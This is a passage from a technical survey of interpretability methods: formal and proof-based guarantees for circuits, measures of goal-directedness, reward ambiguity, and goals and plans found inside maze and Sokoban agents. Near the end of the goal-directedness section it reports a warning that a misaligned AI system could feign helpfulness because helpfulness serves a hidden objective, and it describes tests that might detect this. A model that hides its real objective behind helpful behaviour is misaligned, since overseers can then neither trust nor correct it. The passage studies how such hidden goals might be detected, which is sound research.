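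The later-year circuit held up best. Even on its ten worst unmatched pairs, its top answer was the same as the model's. But it outperformed the model on only 7% of inputs in Shi and colleagues' equivalence test, so it seems to make a small error on almost every input and only rarely a large one.

These worst cases come from random sampling rather than a search for failures, so worse ones may exist. The million unmatched pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat them as only 1,000 independent samples when they calculate confidence levels. By their formula, the largest divergence among 59 independent samples has a 95% chance of being at least as large as the true 95th percentile, which is the 3/n rule again, but no number of samples gives a similar bound on the maximum.

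### Guarantees for a region of inputs

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs. A verifier takes a region of inputs, such as every image whose pixels differ from a given photo by at most a small amount, and computes bounds on the network's output across that region. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied this to circuits. They joined a network and a copy of its circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then used a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

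Their search removes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays within a set tolerance of the network throughout the region. They compared it with a search that checks only sampled inputs, and produced 100 circuits with each method on each of four image tasks. Depending on the task, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits from the sampling search stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. All the verified circuits did, by construction, and they were only slightly larger. On the task of classifying small photos, the verified circuits averaged 19 filters and took about 50 minutes each to find, while those from the sampling search averaged 16 filters and took a quarter of a second.

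Hadad and colleagues also address Niels and Iván's objection that a circuit can pass a minimality test even when researchers could remove a group of its components together. They require the circuit to stay faithful for every input in the region and every value the ablated components could take there. If those values also meet a condition on how they combine, adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. A search that removes one component at a time then ends with a circuit from which no group can be removed.

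The networks were image classifiers used as benchmarks for verifiers, and verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. For language models, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified feature dictionaries one layer at a time, in models from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 2B (about 2 billion parameters). They bounded the dictionary's error over a region of activations around a single sentence and its paraphrases. In GPT-2, the proven bound grew in later layers. The errors they found by searching for bad inputs also grew, so loose proofs don't fully explain the growth.

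Retraining one of GPT-2's dictionaries to make it easier to verify reduced the proven error by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the region for only two or three of the 20 most active features. Part of this instability comes from the model, since replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token 21% of the time. The guarantee also starts at the layer rather than at the model's input, because verifiers can't yet follow all the possible inputs through the whole model. The region at each layer is instead built around the activations of particular altered sentences.

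*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers similar guarantees for attention, for instance that the most attended tokens stay the same when the input changes slightly. All of these results apply only to inputs close to a known one, so they rule out failures caused by small changes but not failures on a different kind of input.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

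Proofs can also measure how good an explanation is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose that a good explanation should allow a short proof of a bound close to the model's true accuracy. Anyone can prove the exact accuracy without understanding the model by running it on every possible input, but that proof is very long. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work, but that bound is uninformative.

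They tried this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. In their explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

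Each proof combines a calculation on the model's weights with a general argument that the calculation never overstates the accuracy. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof must assume the most harmful value. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, the opposite of Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which uses the least harmful constant.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
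|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining error terms | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof works because, in these models, correct answers on certain simple sequences guarantee a correct answer on any mixture of them. It takes about 4 million times less computation than checking every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third proof also relies on the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. Because this is only approximately true, its bound is much looser. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose attention fit that description more closely, which supports using the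 bound to grade an explanation.

However, these proofs give weaker lower bounds on accuracy than sampling does. A proof that accuracy is at least 95.3% leaves about 790,000 sequences on which the model might be wrong. Testing 10,000 random sequences would typically show, with 95% confidence, that accuracy is above 99.8%. The proof's advantage is that it is certain and reflects how much researchers understand about the mechanism, which does not affect the sampling result.

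### Errors that compound

Extending such proofs to larger models is hard because small unexplained errors compound. Gross and colleagues found this when they approximated each matrix that determines attention by its main pattern. The leftover part of each matrix was small and had no structure they could describe. Because they didn't know how these leftovers combine, they had to assume the worst case. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so it proved nothing useful about the model's accuracy.

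The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose each layer can at most double the earlier error and adds 0.1 of its own. After ten layers, the worst-case total error is about 102, even if the real errors mostly cancel.

Most of the later successes involve small networks trained on mathematical tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proved bounds near the true accuracy for a substantial fraction of its models, and argued that earlier explanations of the same kind of network were incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aimed to bound an MLP's behavior without running it on every input, in time proportional to its number of parameters.

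*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tried to automate the process for a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. Its proofs use a crosscoder, a feature dictionary that describes many layers with a single set of latents. The method works in principle for a whole model, but the error terms are so large that the bound is meaningful only within a single MLP layer. One source of error is that several features usually affect the same neuron. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of the loss it had recovered with all its features. Training the crosscoder to concentrate each neuron's input on one feature raised this to 63%.

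### Estimating instead of proving

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case. They cite *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded their project. ARC's approach, which it calls heuristic arguments, is to treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think they are related, and then to revise the estimate.

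For example, suppose 100 unexplained errors are each +1 or −1. A proof has to allow for a total of 100. If the errors are independent and each sign is equally likely, the total is typically around 10 in either direction and has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 30. An estimate that assumes independence could therefore remain useful in a deep network where the worst-case bound is meaningless.

For compact proofs, this is still a proposal. Gross and colleagues leave it to future work, and the 2026 crosscoder method still adds up worst-case errors. A heuristic estimate would also give less assurance than a proof, because the errors might be related in a way nobody has noticed. If an overlooked mechanism gave all 100 errors the same sign on one input in a million, the estimate would be about right on nearly every input but wrong by a factor of ten on the rare ones.

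## Which behavior counts as goal-directed, and toward which goal

Loss recovered is a fraction of a measurable total, the gap between the intact model's loss and a baseline loss. A claim that the known objectives account for 90% of an agent's goal-directed behavior needs a similar total, so researchers first have to decide how much of the behavior is goal-directed. The answer varies across existing definitions, even for simple systems.

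### A thermostat, a wall-follower and a memorized route

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's construction and the laws of physics. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and uses the beliefs and desires such an agent would have. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes from Dennett the principle that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. By this principle, we are not justified in attributing a goal to a falling stone. As *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains, saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, which Newton's laws predict.

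Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into a probability. They describe a system either as a device, which maps its inputs directly to actions, or as an agent, which takes the best action for some goal apart from occasional errors. Starting from even odds,

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the agent descriptions, and $M_d$ is the same average over the device descriptions. They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. When the triangle went straight to one balloon, its actions were about 940 times as likely under the agent descriptions. When it only turned at each wall, they were far more likely under the device descriptions.

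In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would switch to a different policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would go left.

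The definitions differ most clearly on memorized routes, as when a commuter once worked out the fastest way to the station and now walks it without thinking.

| System | Simpler description | Adapts if its actions have different effects |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Roughly a tie | No, but its designers would |
| Reflex, such as turning at every wall | Device | No |
| Memorized route | Agent, if the route is long | No, but the learning that produced it would |
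| Planned route | Agent | Yes |

"Heat when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of a thermostat, so simplicity doesn't favor either one. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on in cold rooms. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent.

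They treat trained policies the same way. A policy with frozen parameters generally won't adapt when its actions have new consequences, so in most cases only the policy together with its training process is an agent. A language model may be an exception, since it can sometimes adjust when its prompt describes a change. Whether researchers include the training process has a large effect on a coverage score. If they test the frozen policy alone, there may be no goal-directed behavior to explain, but if they include training, nearly everything it shaped could count.

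### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, but calculating what share of goal-directed behavior a hypothesis explains requires an amount. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the test depends on which variables a researcher labels as "mechanisms", so its answer can change when the same causal model is drawn differently. Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

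The measure starts with a causal graph. In one example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or right ($S$), moves ($D$), and either gets the cheese or doesn't ($T$). Arrows run from $S$ to $D$, because the mouse sees the cheese, and from both $S$ and $D$ to $T$. The researcher then adds a hypothetical utility $U$ that depends on $T$, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The next step is to work out what behavior this utility predicts. Predicting only perfect behavior would exclude agents that make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility the mouse could achieve. For each one, they take the most random policy that achieves it, meaning the one with the highest entropy, because it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its level of success. With a single decision, these policies have the form

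$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',\,s]}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how strongly utility affects the choice. When $\beta$ is 0, the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows, the policy gets closer to always taking the best action. With several decisions, the formula also includes the value of later choices.

If $\Pi_U$ is the set of all these policies, the goal-directedness of a policy $\pi$ toward $U$ is

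$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right],$$

where $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the agent observes before decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of available actions. In other words, we find the value of $\beta$ that best predicts the agent's choices and subtract the accuracy of a random guess.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction also gives that choice a probability of 0.9, which requires $\beta = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. Using logarithms to base 2, its average log probability is

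$$0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx -0.47.$$

A random guess scores −1, so the mouse's goal-directedness is about 0.53 bits. The maximum for a choice between two actions is 1 bit, which the mouse would reach by always going to the cheese.

A mouse that goes to the cheese only 10% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because the best $\beta$ is now −ln 3 and the sum contains the same two terms in the other order. MacDermott and colleagues see a case for scoring the two mice equally, since consistently missing the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently getting it. They mention that worse-than-random policies could be given a negative sign, which would make this mouse's score −0.53, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity.

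If researchers don't know the utility function, they take the highest score over a whole class of candidates:

$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{U \in \mathcal{U}} \text{MEG}_U(\pi).$$

The class can include every utility function over some chosen variables, and the score then depends heavily on which variables those are. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for reaching the cheese if the cheese is equally often on each side, but a full bit for ending up on the left. If the cheese were on the left in every test, the same mouse would also score a full bit for reaching the cheese.

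Including the agent's own actions among the variables makes the measure useless, because any deterministic policy then counts as perfectly goal-directed toward the actions it takes. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues don't recommend measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs. Leaving out the variable the agent's goal depends on may make the score misleadingly low, so a low score doesn't show that the agent has no goal.

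### What the measure gives as a total

A natural coverage score would divide the score for the known objective by the score for the best objective in the class, which the version with an unknown utility function gives. MacDermott and colleagues don't compute this ratio, but their experiments provide both scores.

The experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it toward the cliff. The agent gains 10 points at the goal, loses 10 on each cliff square, and loses 1 on every other square. The search for unknown utilities used a small neural network trained to assign a value to each square. One experiment enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured how goal-directed the optimal policy was at each size.

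| Squares in the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best utility found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 | 110% |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 | 67% |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 | 50% |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 | 53% |

Each of these policies is optimal for the true reward, yet the ratio for that reward is only 53% when the goal region is large. The agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path better. The low ratio therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a second objective. The 110% ratio is possible because the search for the best utility can get stuck before finding it, which makes the denominator only a lower bound.

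In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues found that mistakes lowered the ratio much further. When a policy took a random action 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found, a ratio of 9%. One likely reason is that the formula assumes serious mistakes are rare, while random mistakes are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. Unlike the environment's reward, a flexible utility function can partly make up for this mismatch.

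### Sampled rewards and unused capabilities

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid specifying a utility function at all. They compare how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{draw a random reward, then find a near-optimal policy})}{P(\pi \mid \text{draw a random policy})}.$$

Suppose an environment has 1,000 possible policies, so a random draw picks each one 0.1% of the time. If drawing a reward before choosing the policy leads to a particular policy 2% of the time, that policy scores 2% / 0.1% = 20. Other versions of the score use sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states, because doing well on them usually requires planning further ahead.

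Computing these probabilities is hard, so Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart. In small random environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy took actions that left it in the same state. Policies that scored as more goal-directed did this less often. Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on math problems, computing the loss on either one random token per text or all of them. A classifier using the models' activations could still distinguish the two kinds of training on a different set of math problems. This shows that sparse feedback leaves a detectable trace in a model, but connecting this to goals relies on an analogy between sparse losses and sparse rewards. The measure also doesn't identify which reward a policy is directed toward, so it could provide a total for a coverage score but not the explained part.

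None of these measures separates an agent that doesn't try from one that can't do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the use an agent makes of its capabilities:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{capable}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

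Here $R_\pi$ is the agent's actual return on a task, and $R_{\text{capable}}$ is the return it would get by fully using its abilities. If a mouse has poor eyesight and can reach the cheese at most 90% of the time, then reaching it 90% of the time scores 1. If the mouse could reach it 100% of the time, the same behavior scores (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. MEG is 0.53 bits in both cases. A mouse with good eyesight that reaches the cheese 10% of the time scores −0.8, so this measure also distinguishes seeking the cheese from avoiding it.

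Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from early 2025 and earlier. In one task, a model had to stack the two tallest of several blocks, using a measuring tool with random error. The researchers first recorded how accurately each model estimated the height of a single block, then simulated the tower it would build with that accuracy. Most models did worse than the simulation. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. A prompt urging the model to make an effort helped, but not enough to close the gap in the case they tested.

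The method assumes that models use more of their ability on the small tasks. If a model also performed below its ability there, it would appear less capable and its score would be too high. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model might stop measuring early because it was trained to keep its answers short, so a score of 0.8 could reflect weak pursuit of the stated goal or strong pursuit of another one.

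### Different rewards, same behavior

Even a perfect prediction of an agent's behavior doesn't identify a unique reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding a constant to a utility function leaves the preferences unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward functions to sentences. Two that look different mean the same thing if they express the same preferences.

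Reward shaping is a less obvious example. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Over a run of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

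If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does, so every policy keeps its rank. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for reaching cheese behind a door, without discounting. Giving the door a potential of 5 adds 5 points for reaching the door and subtracts 5 for leaving it, so the door and the cheese are now worth 5 each and the total is still 10. Someone reading this reward function might conclude that the agent cares about doors, but changing the maze would not reveal any difference in behavior.

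Other reward functions agree only in the environments that researchers have tried, like rewards for reaching the maze exit and for reaching the top right corner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. The paper identifies which reward functions remain possible for different kinds of data, such as expert demonstrations or comparisons between trajectories, and whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a given use. Shaping alone seems harmless for a coverage claim because it doesn't change the agent's preferences. Confusing the exit with the corner is an error, but testing in more mazes can expose it.

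### Goals and planners

Testing an agent in more environments stops helping to identify its goal once we also allow for the agent making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's biases and limitations. Observers see only the policy $\pi = p(R)$, and many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy.

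| Planner | Reward | What it implies about a mouse that goes to the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes reward | $R$ | It wants the cheese and pursues it competently |
| Minimizes reward | $-R$ | It wants to avoid the cheese and always does the worst thing for that aim |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the mouse does, 0 for anything else | It wants to make exactly the moves it makes |
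| Ignores reward and follows $\pi$ | 0 everywhere | It wants nothing |

Minimizing $-R$ is the same calculation as maximizing $R$, so the first two mice behave identically in every maze.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair doesn't reliably identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. A program for any pair contains enough information to compute the policy. The last two pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines, so their programs are about as short as any pair's can be. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so simplicity can't separate the first two pairs.

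A realistic account of a person should be longer, since it must specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with examples rather than a proof. They conclude that inferring a goal requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable planning, which observation alone can't provide.

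All of the measures above depend on such assumptions. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent errs at random, while MEG assumes that worse errors are rarer. Under either assumption, a systematic error can look like a goal. Suppose a mouse always takes a small piece of cheese nearby instead of a large piece far away. It may want as much cheese as possible but plan only a few steps ahead, or it may plan perfectly and dislike walking.

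### Looking inside the agent

One could reply that these ties exist only because we are looking at behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the agent as a function from situations to actions, but two programs can compute the same function in different ways. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network might show which variables it is directed at, in a way that still holds when the environment changes, though they consider this ambitious.

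When two explanations predict the same behavior, examining the network can sometimes show which is better. Suppose a mouse ignores cheese more than five steps away, either because it is shortsighted or because it dislikes walking. If its network represents nothing beyond five steps, the mouse is shortsighted. If the network represents the distant cheese but lowers its value for every step, the dislike of walking is the better explanation. Researchers who find where the network represents the distant cheese can change that representation and see whether the mouse's choice changes. A similar test can distinguish a planned route from a memorized one. Changing the network's representation of the destination should redirect a mouse that plans its route but have no effect on one that follows a fixed list of turns.

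Intervening on the network does not break the tie between $R$ and $-R$. Suppose a network stores 3 for the left path and 7 for the right, then takes the path with the larger number. We can call the numbers values and say that the network seeks the greatest value, or call them costs and say that it seeks the greatest cost. If we change the 3 to 9, the network goes left under either description, and no other intervention can distinguish the two, because they describe the same mechanism. This matters for Armstrong and Mindermann, who want to infer what a person would like an AI system to do. It matters less for explanatory coverage, which concerns the outcome the behavior is organized to bring about, because that outcome is reaching the cheese under either description.

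A more serious difficulty is that the network may not store anything like a reward. Orseau and colleagues point out that the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a high level even without searching ahead. Its weights are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, yet "it wants to win" is a short and useful description. The goal might be a property of the whole policy, with no component that researchers could change to give the network a different goal. If they do find something that looks like a goal, other interpretations may fit equally well, since several algorithms can pass the same interchange interventions. So internal evidence can rule out many pairs of planner and reward, but researchers still have to decide what would count as a goal inside a network.

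### Counting habits, errors and subgoals

Choosing what to count can change a coverage score more than the evidence does. Suppose researchers have sorted 1,000 decisions by a delivery robot. The robot planned 500 of them to achieve its known objective of delivering parcels. Another 200 were habits that also serve deliveries, 150 were for recharging its battery so that it could continue, and 100 were random errors. The remaining 50 served an objective that nobody has identified.

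| How the researchers count | Explained decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out habits and errors, and credit recharging to deliveries | 650 of 700 | 93% |
| The same, but treat recharging as a separate, unexplained objective | 500 of 700 | 71% |
| Include habits and credit them to deliveries | 850 of 900 | 94% |
| Include habits, but credit only planned decisions and recharging | 650 of 900 | 72% |
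| Include everything, with errors as unexplained | 850 of 1,000 | 85% |
| Include habits, but mistake the 50 decisions for errors and leave out all errors | 850 of 850 | 100% |

Abel and Ho describe reward devaluation, a standard way to identify habits. An experimenter removes the reward from an outcome, for instance by moving the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops going to the old location, that is evidence of a goal, whereas continuing suggests a habit. For a coverage score, it seems best to report habits separately, because the known objective may explain why the robot acquired its habits but would mispredict what it does once those habits stop being useful.

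Everitt and colleagues wanted to use the number of measurements a model took as a sign of persistence. But language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so a high count may reflect repetition rather than persistence.

Errors need more caution, because the last row of the table reaches 100% by dismissing an unknown objective as noise. In a similar case from Orseau and colleagues' experiments, a triangle headed for a magenta balloon, then turned around and went to a green one. They scored each description of the triangle by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the path, so lower is better. Describing the triangle as an agent with one fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the 64.5 for describing it as a device, because much of the path looked like a mistake. Describing it as an agent that could switch goals scored 30.3. Leaving errors in the denominator is therefore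 safer until researchers have checked whether the errors favor a particular outcome.

Adding an agent's scores for a goal and its subgoals can count the same behavior twice. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, its goal-directedness toward those variables is at least as high as toward the target. Suppose a mouse gets cheese if and only if it opens a door, and only one of two levers opens the door. If the mouse always chooses that lever, it scores one bit for the door and one bit for the cheese. Adding the scores would give 2 bits for a single binary choice, which can show at most 1 bit of goal-directedness.

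Kenton and colleagues test for subgoals by breaking the link between the intermediate variable and everything it affects, and letting the agent learn about the change. If opening the door no longer affects access to the cheese, a mouse that only wants cheese will stop responding to changes in how the door works, while a mouse that likes open doors for their own sake will keep responding.

A capable AI system's known objective might itself be a subgoal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned objectives may appear helpful because aligned behavior is instrumentally useful. Kenton and colleagues' test could reveal this only if the researchers broke the link between helpfulness and the outcome it served. If they left that outcome out of their causal graph, the link would remain and helpfulness would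 look like a goal in its own right.

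## Explaining agents' actions by goals found inside them

Because an agent's behavior often fits several goals equally well, some researchers have looked for goals and plans inside trained agents. Most of this work studies agents that play simple games, where an experimenter can move the target and see how the agent responds.

### Prediction, editing and removal

Suppose a delivery robot seems to store its destination in one component. Researchers could check whether the stored destination predicts the robot's turns, whether overwriting it sends the robot somewhere else, and whether erasing it stops the deliveries. These results would support different parts of a claim about how much of the robot's behavior the stored destination explains.

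Testing predictions comes closest to measuring what share of the behavior a hypothesis accounts for. If the stored address correctly predicts 800 of the robot's 1,000 turns, the hypothesis fits 80% of them. But a random address might predict 500 turns by chance, which would make the baseline 50%. The robot might also ignore the component that stores the address, just as a model can encode the length of a sentence without using it.

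Editing the component shows that it can cause the robot's choices. But the success rate of the edits does not measure what share of ordinary choices the component explains, because a large edit can override influences that would normally determine the choice, or act through a pathway that is normally inactive.

Removing the component that stores a delivery robot's destination address tests whether the hypothesis leaves something out. If deliveries continue, the robot must have another copy of the address or another reason to go there. If they stop and the robot otherwise drives normally, deliveries depended on that component. Any purposeful behavior that remains, such as a detour past the same shop every evening, needs a separate explanation. A claim that the known objectives account for everything an agent pursues therefore depends heavily on removal tests.

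### Cheese and corners

The earlier example of an agent that learns to head for the top right corner has a real counterpart. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

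Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the agent's choice from the maze alone. They used about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. This improvement is (82.4 − 71.4) / (100 − 71.4), or 38%, of the gap between always guessing "cheese" and perfect accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although only the steps affect how long the route takes.

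They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly lines up with the maze. By looking at pictures of these grids, they found 11 channels whose activations were high wherever the cheese was. To test them, they swapped in the same channels' activations from another maze. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

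The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location. This problem looks larger in the appendix, which uses a version of causal scrubbing. Swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed the action probabilities by 1.26%, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping in activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place still changed them by 0.88%, or 70% as much. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

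Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations was often enough to make the agent walk to the matching part of the maze. To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese and scored each target square by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions leading there. The average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These scores reflect the probability of each step, not how often the agent reached the target. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only 2.6% of the time, although it could make a mistake and still arrive later.

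The agent was harder to steer to squares far from its usual route to the top right. Real cheese attracted the agent to a square more reliably than any edit did, so Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they did not find.

For removal, they took the difference between the layer's activations with and without the cheese and subtracted it while the agent moved. Across 100 mazes, this substantially reduced the probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork. The agent often behaved as if the cheese were hidden, though in a few mazes it didn't. Because the subtraction affects the whole layer, it doesn't test whether the 11 channels are enough.

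The results were different for the corner. Adding a similar "top-right vector" made the agent more likely to head there, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to. The agent's pursuit of the corner therefore doesn't seem to depend on the vector ordinarily. Perhaps the network has no single representation of the corner as a destination and has instead learned to favor moves up and to the right.

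Nobody measured the share of the agent's actions that the cheese channels explain. The 40% is not that share, because even a perfect cheese-seeker would make the same turn at a fork if the cheese's old and new locations were down the same passage. To interpret the 40%, we would need to know how often moving the real cheese changes the agent's action. The 38% is closer to a coverage score, but it applies to a rule based on distances rather than to the channels, and it includes only one choice per maze.

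### Plans without a separate goal

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that had no built-in model of the game. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the agent's activations than with the board alone.

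Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving, which gave it more time to compute. Early routes were sometimes impossible, and the agent replaced them.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

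| Route and vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked about 30% of the time in most cases, so even a meaningless edit can redirect an agent. The trained vectors did much better, especially in the last layer. But an edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the level, putting every box on a target by a different route. These edits therefore show that the agent uses a plan, but not where it represents the goal that the plan serves.

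Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. They found that individual channels hold the plan, so no probe is needed to read it. For example, a high value on a square in one channel means a box there will later move right. The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so that another route can replace them.

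They sorted the network's 96 channels into 59 that hold paths and 37 that don't. At each step, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step. Doing this to the path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the others. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels. The erasure removed the agent's memory of its plan, but the agent could still see the board and compute a new short-term plan.

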